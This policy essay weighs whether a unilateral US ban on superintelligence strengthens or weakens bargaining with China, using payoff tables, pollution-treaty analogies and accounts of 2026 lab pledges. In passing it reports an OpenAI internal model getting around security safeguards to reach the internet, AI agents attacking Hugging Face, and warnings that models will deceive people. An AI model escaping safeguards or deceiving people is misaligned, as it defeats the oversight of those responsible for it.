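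Some treaties proposed to slow the AI race would leave developers a way around them. The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of data centres they add. Satellites could check compliance, and the limit might delay superintelligence considerably, but developers could still make progress by improving their algorithms. Leahy and Alfour note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train, and that an equivalent model now costs about $73.

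Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. If a treaty capped only the size of training runs, then after two years a developer at the cap could build a system that would have needed nine times as much computation at the start. Their draft therefore also prohibits research into better algorithms. It bans new training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the American bill.

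An American ban would make at least one kind of weak treaty pointless. If US law stopped American companies from building superintelligence, a treaty that allowed both countries to build it would benefit only China. Chinese negotiators would know that their American counterparts had no reason to offer such a treaty.

However, the ban would not stop the president from signing a treaty that required very little of China, and it might even encourage him to. Once the United States had halted, it would be better off with a treaty that restrained a few Chinese projects than with no treaty. Schelling's house buyer could insist on $16,000 because he lost nothing by walking away, but a country that had already halted would get its worst outcome if it walked away.

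American negotiators would need something else to withhold in order to hold out for more, and advanced chips are an obvious candidate. Congress could forbid the executive branch to relax export controls until China had passed and enforced a comparable ban. The president could not then concede the chips too early, and China would have something to gain by meeting the American demand. The sponsors' summary mentions export controls as a way to prevent superintelligence abroad, but it sets no terms for a treaty to meet.

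A law that did set such terms could also prevent useful agreements. Scher and colleagues imagine reaching their treaty in stages, as countries have often done in arms control. The United States and China would first promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. Later they would exchange confidential information about their most dangerous systems and give notice of large training runs. None of these early agreements would ban superintelligence. To rule out a weak treaty without blocking them, Congress would have to forbid agreements that authorise superintelligence but permit those that merely do not prohibit it.

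### What the sacrifice reveals

When the country leading in advanced AI proposes that everyone stop, its rivals may suspect a trick to preserve its lead. They have less reason to suspect this if it stops first, because it is putting that lead at risk.

A country's ban on its own advanced AI is evidence that its government fears the technology. A government that expected to control superintelligence and dominate its rivals with it would give up a great deal by banning it, while one that expected superintelligence to destroy it would give up little. China could therefore infer from an American ban that American leaders really were afraid. Chinese leaders might then become more afraid too, since the United States has the most advanced models and its officials may know things about them that Chinese officials don't.

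Critics of the bill strengthen this argument by stressing how much the country would lose. ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, called the ban "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, higher productivity and lower costs for families. The more of this Beijing believes, the more sincere the ban will look.

Some prominent Chinese experts already share the fear of advanced AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* reports that the policy scholar Xue Lan called the idea of a US–China race an "inaccurate narrative"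 at the panel. None of them decides Chinese policy, but an American ban would help them answer colleagues who say that the United States will never stop developing advanced AI.

Beijing might read the ban differently, though. Sanders and Casar announced it as a way to stop "AI oligarchs", so a Chinese official could see it as a dispute between the American left and the technology industry. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) notes that Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI. If Congress passed the ban over his veto, it would show what legislators feared, but China would still be negotiating with a president who disagreed with them.

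The bill's supporters inside the industry may be more persuasive, because they know the technology and earn their living from it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". But even if Beijing believed that Scholz and every member of Congress were sincere, it could still think they were wrong.

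### Giving up something that nobody should want

Many supporters of a ban would object to calling it a sacrifice. Scher argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over its enemies, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner too. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against racing China to build human-level AI, predicts that "the only winners will be machines". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explore how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. If these writers are right about the danger, a country loses nothing by banning superintelligence, whatever its rival does.

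In Katzke and Futerman's hypothetical, the United States builds advanced AI because the risk of losing control of it, 10%, is lower than the 20% risk that China will build it. If the United States put the risk of losing control at 30%, it would do better to stop, even without any promise from China.

But a government that believed this would stop without a law. If China already expected the United States to stop, a ban would do no harm but would provide no leverage. It provides leverage only if China learns something new from it. China would do so now, because Trump has told the United Nations that the United States is in a race and intends to stay ahead. If China's payoffs are those in table B, learning that the United States had stopped would be enough to make it halt.

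Giving up an option that would be disastrous to use can still weaken a negotiator, because the option may work as a threat. If Chinese leaders fear a reckless American project, they might accept limits to prevent it, even if the project would be a disaster for Americans too. A supporter of the ban can answer that nobody should threaten to build a machine that might kill everyone, and that China would stop believing the threat once American leaders admitted they expected to die too. But American leaders have not admitted this, and for now China has good reason to think they will race.

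Some people who fear superintelligence would therefore keep competing during the talks. Mark Beall (2025), a former Pentagon AI official, told a House committee that the race "cannot be won – only survived". He still wanted to tell Beijing that America would out-compete it commercially and militarily, while staying open to a narrow dialogue on superintelligence and perhaps a deal both sides could verify.

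The claim that a country loses nothing from a ban is also much easier to defend for superintelligence than for the technology that leads to it. Leahy and Alfour make this distinction themselves. They say that chips and existing models are useful in war, biology, mathematics and software, and that giving up any of these alone would hurt the United States. The Sanders and Casar bill would restrict that technology too. By ControlAI's own reasoning, then, much of what the bill would stop is worth something to the United States, and so might be worth something to its negotiators.

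## The case that a ban gives away a concession

Negotiators rarely give the other side what it wants before getting something in return. China presumably wants American companies to stop building AI that the United States could use to dominate it. Critics of a ban say that Washington should therefore offer to stop only as part of a deal, because if it stopped first, China would already have the most valuable thing a treaty could give it.

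### Who objects to stopping first

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has opposed a halt all year, although his reasons have shifted. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that if companies in democracies stopped or slowed down, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". He thought AI was too valuable to their economies and armies for them to stop, and he saw no meaningful way to enforce a halt.

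Taken literally, this leaves nothing to bargain over. If China would refuse any offer, the United States would lose its lead through a ban but would not lose a chance at a treaty. Amodei's later essays leave more room for a deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he proposed that AI companies slow down together and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He was worried by how fast AI was speeding up AI research and by the attack on Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the United States to seek an understanding with China on safety without relaxing its export controls.

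*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) also reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down by no more than the lead American companies hold over Chinese projects. A country six months ahead could spend those six months on safety, but an unconditional ban would continue after the lead was gone. Amodei runs Anthropic, and the American bill would stop much of its work, so he has a commercial reason to dislike the bill, though his own proposals would also slow the company.

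A cruder version of the objection is common in the press. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, complains that even the slower pace Amodei proposes would make it harder for the United States to reach superintelligence first. But this would count equally against a treaty that stopped both countries, since neither would then get there first. It is an argument for racing, and doesn't show that a country should save a halt to trade in negotiations.

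In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Carl Shulman, who has long researched the risks of advanced AI, supported agreements between governments to restrain their own companies, but opposed a unilateral American pause while the United States is clearly ahead. He argued that a pause would narrow the lead, and that in a closer race each country would have less time to make its AI safe and be less able to stop later, when stopping mattered most.

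Shulman compared this to nuclear weapons. He favours international agreements to cut arsenals, and thinks a country can sensibly make some cuts alone, as a gesture of good faith, as long as it keeps enough weapons to deter an attack. But he would not want NATO to destroy all its nuclear weapons at once and hope that Russia and China followed.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wants a worldwide halt and drafted the treaty described earlier, calls a halt by the leading country alone "most likely insufficient" because the country in second place would catch up and carry on. The team was discussing how to prevent superintelligence, not how to bargain. Still, its prediction implies that if the United States passed a ban and the talks then failed, the ban would delay superintelligence, but China would eventually build it.

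### Dividing a deal worth ten

Suppose a treaty that halts advanced AI development in both countries is worth 10 points in total, which they can divide by adjusting other terms, such as tariffs or chip sales. If the talks fail, both race to build it, and each gets 3 points. The treaty therefore adds 4 points to their combined total. If they split those equally, each gets its walk-away outcome of 3 points plus 2 more, or 5.

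Now suppose the United States passes an unconditional ban before the talks. If the talks fail, only China will be racing, an outcome worth 1 to the United States and 5 to China. A treaty still adds 4 points, split evenly, so the United States ends up with 3 and China with 7. Without the ban, the United States would have got 3 even if the talks had failed.

If the American walk-away outcome is *a* and the Chinese one is *c*, the American share of the 10 points is

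*a* + (10 − *a* − *c*)/2 = 5 + (*a* − *c*)/2.

The split depends only on the difference between the two countries' walk-away outcomes. The ban takes one point from the United States by making failure worse for Americans, and another by making it better for China. If failure became worse for both countries by the same amount, the split would stay at 5 and 5.

An American ban could also prevent a deal altogether by eliminating the bargaining range. If racing alone were worth more than 9 points to China, no division of the 10 points could leave both countries better off than they would be without a treaty.

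The example has the same structure as table A, in which China gains by racing alone. In table B, China would halt once it believed the American ban, and the United States would not have to offer anything in return. So the objection depends on China being able and willing to race ahead during an American ban. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect China to win if America slows down have misread Beijing's capabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds no obvious public sign that China is trying to build superintelligence before the United States does.

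A ban may also slow China directly. Chinese companies train some of their models on the output of stronger American ones, and *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that a slower American industry would leave those companies less to copy or steal. If China gained only 1 point from the American ban instead of 2, the split would be 3.5 and 6.5, so the concession would be smaller but would not disappear.

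Supporters of a ban may accept worse terms if the ban makes a treaty more likely. Shulman warned against steps that help only slightly if they succeed and do great harm if they fail, and a ban could be such a step. Suppose that without a ban, the United States has a 20% chance of a treaty worth 5 to it and an 80% chance of failure worth 3, for an average of 3.4. With a ban, failure is worth only 1. Even if the treaty were still worth 5, its chance would have to rise to 60% for the United States to do as well on average. If the ban also cut the American share to 3, the United States would do worse than 3.4 even if the treaty were certain.

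These figures are invented and leave out any danger from racing during the talks. A reader who thinks this danger is large will get a very different answer.

### The threat of throttling

A country that is behind in AI has a particular reason to dislike a mutual halt, because it would preserve the leader's advantage. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Beijing would pause while American firms were ahead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten policies that would slow China's AI to get a deal that binds both countries.

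Suppose China expects racing to be worth 3 and a treaty that leaves it behind to be worth only 2, so it refuses to sign. If the United States can credibly threaten to restrict China's AI until racing is worth only 1, China does better to sign. The threat lowers what China gets if talks fail, while the treaty is still worth 2.

Washington's most obvious tool is its control over advanced chips. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, reports that Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, the main Chinese supplier. Estimates it cites from the Institute for Progress imply that American AI chip production in 2026, measured by computing power, will be roughly 40 to 110 times Huawei's. If these figures are about right, China still has much to gain from access to American chips.

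Withholding chips may not be enough, however. WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will not keep China from developing advanced AI. The Australian article notes that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing chips for a Huawei phone that the controls were meant to prevent. But production estimates suggest that China can't yet make AI chips by the million. Controls could also work without stopping China if they made racing less attractive than a treaty. They will get weaker if China's factories improve.

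The United States could also waste the threat. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of controls on chips and computing power. If Washington relaxed the controls in exchange for, for example, larger Chinese purchases of American crops, it would have less to offer China for a halt. Strict enforcement would keep the pressure on China, but would help win a treaty only if Chinese leaders believed that signing would get the controls relaxed. They may have little reason to believe this if they see the existing controls as an attempt to keep China behind forever.

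An American ban on superintelligence would leave the export controls in place, so the United States would keep some leverage. The table adds throttling to the earlier example, on the assumption that it lowers China's walk-away outcome by 2 points and does not lower that of the United States.

| American policy | Walk-away outcomes (US, China) | Split of the 10 points (US, China) |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
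| Race and threaten to throttle | 3, 1 | 6, 4 |
| Ban | 1, 5 | 3, 7 |
| Ban and threaten to throttle | 1, 3 | 4, 6 |

Throttling China recovers half of what the ban loses. In practice it might recover less, because its effect may depend on whether anyone else is racing. Throttling makes China fall further behind American companies if they are still competing, but if they have stopped, it only delays China in reaching first place.

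### Two results from the economics of pollution

Environmental economists studied a similar problem in the 1990s. Campaigners wanted their own governments to cut pollution without waiting for an international agreement, partly to set an example. Michael Hoel's *Global Environmental Problems* (1991) examined how such a cut would affect the agreement.

In his model, two countries each benefit from activities that cause pollution, and both are harmed by the total. One of them commits to polluting less than its own interests would justify. If there are no negotiations, this reduces total pollution. The other country may pollute somewhat more, because an extra tonne does less harm when the air is cleaner, but by less than the first country cuts. For instance, if the first country cut 10 tonnes, the other might add 3, and the total would fall by 7.

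The result can change if the countries negotiate afterwards. The first country will make expensive cuts even if the talks fail, while the second gets cleaner air for free. The second can therefore hold out for an agreement under which it cuts less and the first cuts more. Hoel showed that total pollution can then be higher than if the first country had behaved selfishly until the talks. This could happen if, for example, further cuts were so expensive for the first country that it cut only a little more, while the second used its stronger position to pollute much more.

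In the split of 10, the ban changed only who got the points. In Hoel's model, an unselfish first step can also make the treaty less effective, which matters even to supporters of a ban who do not care which country gets the better deal. In AI talks, China would have less to fear from failure, so it might insist on a higher limit for training runs or on fewer inspections. A treaty weakened in this way might not prevent superintelligence.

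Hoel's result depends on the countries bargaining over pollution alone. If they could also pay each other freely, they would agree on the level of pollution that was best for them jointly, and the early cut would affect only who paid whom. The United States and China can bargain over chips and tariffs as well as limits on AI, so their situation falls between these two cases.

Wolfgang Buchholz and Kai Konrad (1994), in *Global Environmental Problems and the Strategic Choice of Technology*, considered countries that choose their technology before they decide how much pollution to cut, or before they negotiate. They found that such a country may deliberately choose a technology that makes cuts expensive, even when a better one costs no more to adopt.

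To see why, suppose two towns share a polluted lake. A clean lake is worth $6 million to each, and one filter can clean it. A good filter costs $5 million to run and a bad one costs $8 million. If both towns own good filters, they can run one, split the cost and gain $3.5 million each. But if one town owns only a bad filter, it would never clean the lake alone, because that would cost more than a clean lake is worth to it. The other town would, since it would still come out $1 million ahead. The town with the bad filter would then gain the full $6 million without paying anything.

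Both towns can reason this way, since each does better with a bad filter whatever the other buys. But if both buy bad filters, neither will act alone, and they have to share the cost of running one. Each then gains $2 million, compared with $3.5 million if both had bought good filters.

A country with huge data centres and an industry that depends on them would find it expensive to halt advanced AI. Its rival therefore has reason to believe that it won't halt without getting something in return, and may have to offer more. A country that bans its own advanced AI has shown that it will bear the cost of stopping without any help, so its rival has less reason to offer a concession.

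### How well pollution stands in for AI

Both papers assume that a country's early choice is visible and will still hold if the talks fail. An unconditional ban is visible at least as law, since anyone can read the statute, and it is meant to hold whether or not talks succeed. In both papers, one country's restraint also benefits the other. The same is true of a ban, since China would be safer from an American superintelligence if the United States stopped building one, whether or not China did anything in return.

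The comparison with pollution fits the danger of AI less well. Pollution adds up, so a cut by one country removes some of the harm even if others carry on, but a single uncontrolled superintelligence could be enough for a catastrophe. If China builds one five years after an American ban, the ban has delayed the danger by five years without removing any of it. The United States also can't remove the danger alone, so China could not rely on an American ban for complete safety. The towns' reason for owning bad filters is therefore weaker here, although a country might still exaggerate the cost of halting to get more compensation.

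A polluter doesn't gain power over its neighbours by polluting. If the only country with a superintelligence could dominate all the others, China's outcome without a deal might improve much more after an American ban than the second country's does in Hoel's pollution model, and the objection would be stronger for AI than for pollution. But if Chinese leaders came to believe that nobody could control a superintelligence, they would see little value in racing alone, and the ban wouldn't strengthen their bargaining position.

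In the economists' models, the countries also know each other's costs and benefits from the start. The other side therefore can't learn anything from an American cut, which rules out the argument that a ban would reveal how frightened American leaders were. In Hoel's model, a cut also gives the second country, if anything, a reason to pollute more, whereas a country that races out of fear might respond to a ban by racing less. Much of the result depends on this assumption about how the other country responds, which is the most disputed one for AI.

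The models also don't deal with cheating on an agreement. Without reliable inspections, a government could bargain well for a Chinese halt and still get only a promise. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models AI restraint directly and takes secret advances into account. It still supports the critics in one respect, because it finds that a country that restrains its AI alone is left exposed, though both countries benefit if both do so. It also finds that domestic rules to slow AI can raise the risk for the whole world.

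### The cost of holding on to the chip

A bargaining chip is something a government builds or keeps in order to give it up in talks. Most chips are harmless while the government holds them, but an American superintelligence project would be a strange one, because its progress towards completion is the danger that the treaty is supposed to prevent.

In the earlier example, a treaty is worth 5 to the United States if it races during the talks and 3 if it bans superintelligence first. We can assume, in the ban's favor, that a treaty is certain either way and that only American racing is dangerous in the meantime. If a disaster counts as 0, the United States should accept up to a 40% chance of one to get the better terms. If a disaster counts as −100, it should accept less than 2%. Much of the dispute between people who fear a bad deal and people who fear superintelligence comes from how bad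 they think a disaster would be.

Amodei's own warnings make the second answer hard to dismiss. He wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposes to keep developing AI more slowly, which keeps some leverage and reduces some of the risk.

Continued racing might also provoke China instead of persuading it. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot just stop while China continues. But he cites a warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it was too late. A larger American lead strengthens the American bargaining position by making failed talks worse for China, but it also makes China more desperate.

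The talks could also become an excuse for delay. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes governments that all endorse "responsible AI" and then postpone or weaken limits because they fear falling behind. A government that is racing to improve its terms can always argue for delaying an agreement another year to improve them further.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would reverse Amodei's order. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard for a deal. But he would resume research if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. Because he too would keep the option to race, his plan mainly risks the time lost during the talks, which is much less than a permanent ban would risk.

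Bargaining chips are also difficult to trade once people depend on them. In 1973 Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, supported a long-range cruise missile partly to have something to bargain with in arms talks with the Soviet Union. The Pentagon came to value the missile and resisted limits on it, and the United States began deploying it in the early 1980s. The tactic doesn't always fail, though. NATO deployed missiles in Europe before the 1987 treaty that removed them.

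Advanced AI would be harder to trade away than the cruise missile was. Private companies are building it to make money, and their investors, customers and employees would oppose giving it up. The armed forces may come to rely on it too. Each year of racing would give American negotiators more to offer, but it would also make it harder for them to get permission for a deal.

A ban also gives away a concession only if someone would otherwise have traded it. At present nobody in the White House is offering to halt American AI in return for a Chinese halt, and Trump has said he intends to win. Under that policy, the treaty worth 5 points to each side wouldn't happen, so a ban doesn't forfeit it. However, Congress is very unlikely to ban superintelligence unless American politics changes. A majority large enough to pass a ban, and perhaps to override a veto, could also put heavy pressure on the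 president to offer China a joint halt first.

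## The case for a ban that depends on the rival

An unconditional ban hurts the United States if China takes advantage of it. A third group would therefore make the ban conditional, so that American companies would resume developing advanced AI if China raced to build it.

Under this law, China can't race alone, so it can't get the 4 points that gave it a reason to do so in table A. In both tables A and B, it gets 3 if both countries halt and 1 if both race, so it does better to halt. The table below compares the results, assuming that each country expects the other to race when there is no ban. The American payoff comes first.

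| American law | Table A (racing alone pays 4) | Table B (racing alone pays 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | Both race: 1, 1 | Both race: 1, 1 |
| Unconditional ban | China races: 0, 4 | Both halt: 3, 3 |
| Conditional ban | Both halt: 3, 3 | Both halt: 3, 3 |

The conditional ban does at least as well as the others in both tables, so Washington wouldn't need to know which table describes China. It would still need to know that China prefers a joint halt to a joint race. If Chinese leaders would rather race from behind than stay in second place forever, a joint halt is worth less than 1 to them, and no conditional ban will make them stop.

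Lifland's plan is close to this position. He would pause now and resume only if talks failed and China was determined to race. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects the United States will need China's cooperation.

### A threat that nobody wants to carry out

A conditional ban includes a threat to resume, but a country that has called racing deadly may well prefer not to carry it out.

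Suppose American leaders value a race between both countries at −10 and China racing alone at −8, perhaps because two hurried projects are more likely than one to lose control of a superintelligence. If China resumes, the United States gets −8 by staying halted and −10 by resuming, so it stays halted. China can predict this, so in table A it would race and get its 4 points, and the conditional ban would have the same effect as an unconditional one.

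The threat to resume building superintelligence is believable if American leaders fear Chinese domination more than they fear the technology. Supporters of a ban hope it would convince Beijing that American leaders sincerely fear superintelligence, but the more convinced Beijing is, the less it will believe that they would start building it again.

Congress could deal with this by naming an event that automatically ends the ban, as it did in a 1992 law on American nuclear tests. No official would have to order a race, because companies would restart on their own to make money. Anyone who wanted to stop them would have to get a new ban through Congress and past the president.

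Automatic resumption is risky because the United States gets −10 if China races anyway. Suppose a joint halt is still worth 3 to the United States, and the probability that China races despite the threat is *r*. The automatic law then gives the United States an average of 3(1 − *r*) − 10*r*, or 3 − 13*r*. In table A, China is certain to race if the threat is empty, which leaves the United States with −8. The automatic law is therefore better unless *r* is above 11/13, or about 85%. In table B, China would halt even without a threat, so automatic resumption would only add the risk of starting a race by mistake.

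A milder threat might be easier to believe. If the talks failed, Lifland would want the United States to develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. This would be less dangerous for Americans than an all-out race, but it would give China less reason to halt.

The United States could also threaten something other than resumption. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Amodei answers worries about China partly by pointing to other ways of restraining it and asks Congress to pass three bills to that end. If the law tightened chip controls when China resumed, American leaders would probably be glad to carry it out, so Schelling would have called it a warning. But the United States already restricts chips heavily, so it may have little left to add.

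### Noticing that the rival has resumed

China can be deterred from racing only if it sees a high enough chance of being caught. Let *q* be the probability that the United States notices a secret project. In table A, China gets 1 if it is caught, because both countries then race, and 4 if it is not. Its average payoff from cheating is therefore 4 − 3*q*, which is less than the 3 it gets from halting only if *q* is above one third. In table B, China does better to halt whatever the value of *q*, since even an undetected project is worth only 2.

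False alarms also weaken the deterrent. If the ban ends by mistake while China is complying, both countries go back to racing and China gets 1 instead of 3. With a false alarm probability of *f*, complying is worth 3 − 2*f* to China. If the United States would catch 60% of secret projects, cheating is worth 2.2, so China complies only if *f* is below 40%. Congress could catch more cheating by making the trigger more sensitive, but if it went off at every rumour, China would have little reason to comply.

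### Three ways to write the law

Congress could make the ban start when China passes a matching law. It could start the ban now and have it lapse if China resumes developing advanced AI. Or it could set an expiry date, so that the ban continues only if Congress renews it. The table shows how each might work.

| | Waits for a Chinese law | Starts now, lapses on a trigger | Expires unless renewed |
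|---|---|---|---|
| **Who certifies** | The president | The president, advised by intelligence agencies | Congress, by voting |
| **Evidence** | The text of the Chinese law, and any signs of enforcement | Satellite images, chip purchases, electricity use, released models, informants | Whatever persuades a majority |
| **Speed** | Weeks after China passes its law | Days to months after the first signs | Up to a full renewal period |
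| **Effect of a false alarm** | The United States halts while China races | A working halt ends | The ban lapses although China complied |

An American ban that takes effect only after China passes its own preserves American leverage, because companies keep working until then. For the same reason, it does nothing in the meantime for people who fear what those companies are building. It would be easy to see whether China had passed a ban, but the ban might not mean much, since China could copy the American text and then not enforce it, or exempt its army. The president should therefore have to certify that China has actually closed projects, which would take longer and require better evidence.

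Laws of this kind can also deadlock, because if each country's ban starts only once the other's is in force, neither ever starts. American states avoided this problem in their agreement to elect the president by national popular vote. Each state passes the law separately, and all the laws take effect together once states with a majority of the electoral votes have passed it. An American and a Chinese ban could similarly start on the same day.

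A ban that starts now and lapses if China resumes work on advanced AI depends heavily on who decides that China has resumed. A president could adjust the standard of proof to suit the policy he wanted, accepting one ambiguous satellite photo if he wanted to race or asking for more studies if he feared a race. The Pressler Amendment, a 1985 law, shows how politics can affect such decisions. It cut off most American aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and Bush kept certifying this through 1989, despite growing evidence of a weapons programme, while they needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Bush stopped in 1990, after the Soviet army had left.

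An independent panel might be harder to pressure, although Beijing would hardly consider an American panel neutral. The law could also give China a few weeks to answer an accusation before the ban lapsed. This would keep some false accusations from ending the ban, but it would also give China more time if it were cheating. Schelling advised tying threats to visible acts. The release of a model above a set level of ability would be one such trigger, but a country can train and use such a model without releasing it.

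An expiry date makes the threat to lift the ban more credible, because the ban would end without anyone having to vote for a race. But Congress often fails to act for reasons that have little to do with foreign governments. For example, the federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, ten years after it became law, because Congress did not renew it. If China thought the AI ban would probably lapse whatever China did, it would gain little by complying. China could also start racing again just after a renewal. If the ban came up for renewal every two years, China could race for almost two years before it expired.

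No version avoids all of these problems. For someone who thinks the danger is close, the best compromise is probably a ban that starts now and lapses if a visible trigger occurs, with a short period for disputing the evidence. Someone who is mainly worried about losing to China would do better with the law that takes effect only once China meets its conditions.

### Proposals triggered by danger

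Some existing proposals are conditional in a different way. Otto Barten, founder of the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in Time magazine in November 2024. Its members, which would have to include at least the United States and China, would agree to halt unsafe training if AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes would decide when that had happened.

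A fact about AI triggers this treaty, whereas a conditional ban depends on what the rival does. This could make the treaty easier to sign, because a government that thinks the danger is far off would not expect to give up anything soon. But the institutes would have to agree that the trigger had been met just when AI was most valuable, and a government that wanted to continue developing AI could dispute their tests.

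*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper, applies a similar idea to companies, which would pause if tests found dangerous capabilities in a model. It describes four versions. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree as a group to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they all submit to a single auditor and pause if any developer's model fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause. A single auditor would solve part of the certification problem, since no company would have to trust a competitor's judgement. The paper warns that companies that agree to pause together might violate antitrust law.

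### What the AI companies promised in 2026

In 2026, AI companies faced a similar problem to the two countries. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on June 4 Anthropic became the first leading lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July, 1,171 employees of leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. It said every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and it did not commit any company to doing so. Fortune (2026) explained that the labs wanted neutral rules that would hold every company to the same limits at the same time.

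In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei separated what he would do alone from what he would do only with others. Anthropic committed unconditionally to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. A slowdown would require other companies to join, with help from their governments where the law was an obstacle. A global slowdown would also require China to join.

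*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three of his rivals endorsed the essay the same day. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct. None of these messages set a limit or a date. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, people would know they were just trying to get regulation that suited them.

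Altman did promise that OpenAI, like Anthropic, would work with embedded evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Both companies have since followed through. In late November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations that month.

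Both companies have also delayed training without waiting for anyone else. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI did so in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) adds that Anthropic will wait longer if it has not met its safety standards by then. Anthropic has moved more than 100 extra employees to safety projects and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. OpenAI said publicly that its pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

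These delays depended on each company's own safety work, not on what competitors did. They are evidence that a company can slow down alone for a few weeks, but not that it could do so for the years a ban would require.

The pledges that depend on others have produced much less. The companies have not agreed on a common limit on the pace of development. In September, Leicht and Singer (2026) pointed out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the industry had yet to decide what counted as a slower pace, which might mean limits on models' abilities, on computing power, or on the resources that companies put into developing new models. They also warned that the science of checking compliance was still young and that Trump might use antitrust law to block coordination.

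There is no agreement with China on pace either, and Beijing rejected the idea within days. Amodei had expected a speed limit on self-improving AI to be harder to negotiate than shared tests before release or a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. According to ABC News, he argued that a country that slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. If he is right, a country would lose little by offering to slow down, but that offer is much smaller than a halt.

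On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is therefore adopting a short wait alone and supporting a longer one if every company has to follow it. But Amodei has not promised that Anthropic will wait 60 days if OpenAI does, so a competitor can't secure a longer wait from Anthropic by adopting one itself. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the news, which suggests that investors did not expect the 14-day wait to cost much.

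Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but nobody outside the company can tell when that condition has been met.

### Europe's offer of 20% or 30%

The European Union made a similar offer on climate change in March 2007. Its leaders promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. They would raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. They wanted the offer to help bring about a new global treaty at the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009.

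Nobody had defined "comparable", and the EU's own governments would have to decide whether others had met the condition. The larger cut also wasn't automatic. Under the EU's 2009 law on emissions trading, if the EU signed a treaty requiring cuts of more than 20%, the European Commission would have three months to write a report. It could then propose new legislation, which governments and the European Parliament would have to approve.

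Other countries brought much smaller offers to Copenhagen. The United States proposed cutting its emissions by about 17% from their 2005 level, which would have left them only about 4% below their 1990 level. China offered to reduce its emissions per unit of economic output by 40–45%, so its total could keep rising as the economy grew. Several countries, including Japan, Australia and Norway, also made their larger cuts conditional on what others did, so many of the best offers depended on one another.

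On the last day, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the main terms of the Copenhagen Accord in a meeting with no European leader present. The accord contained no binding cuts, and the full conference only "took note" of it. The EU decided that its condition had not been met and stayed at 20%. It repeated the offer of 30% in January 2010 but never adopted that target.

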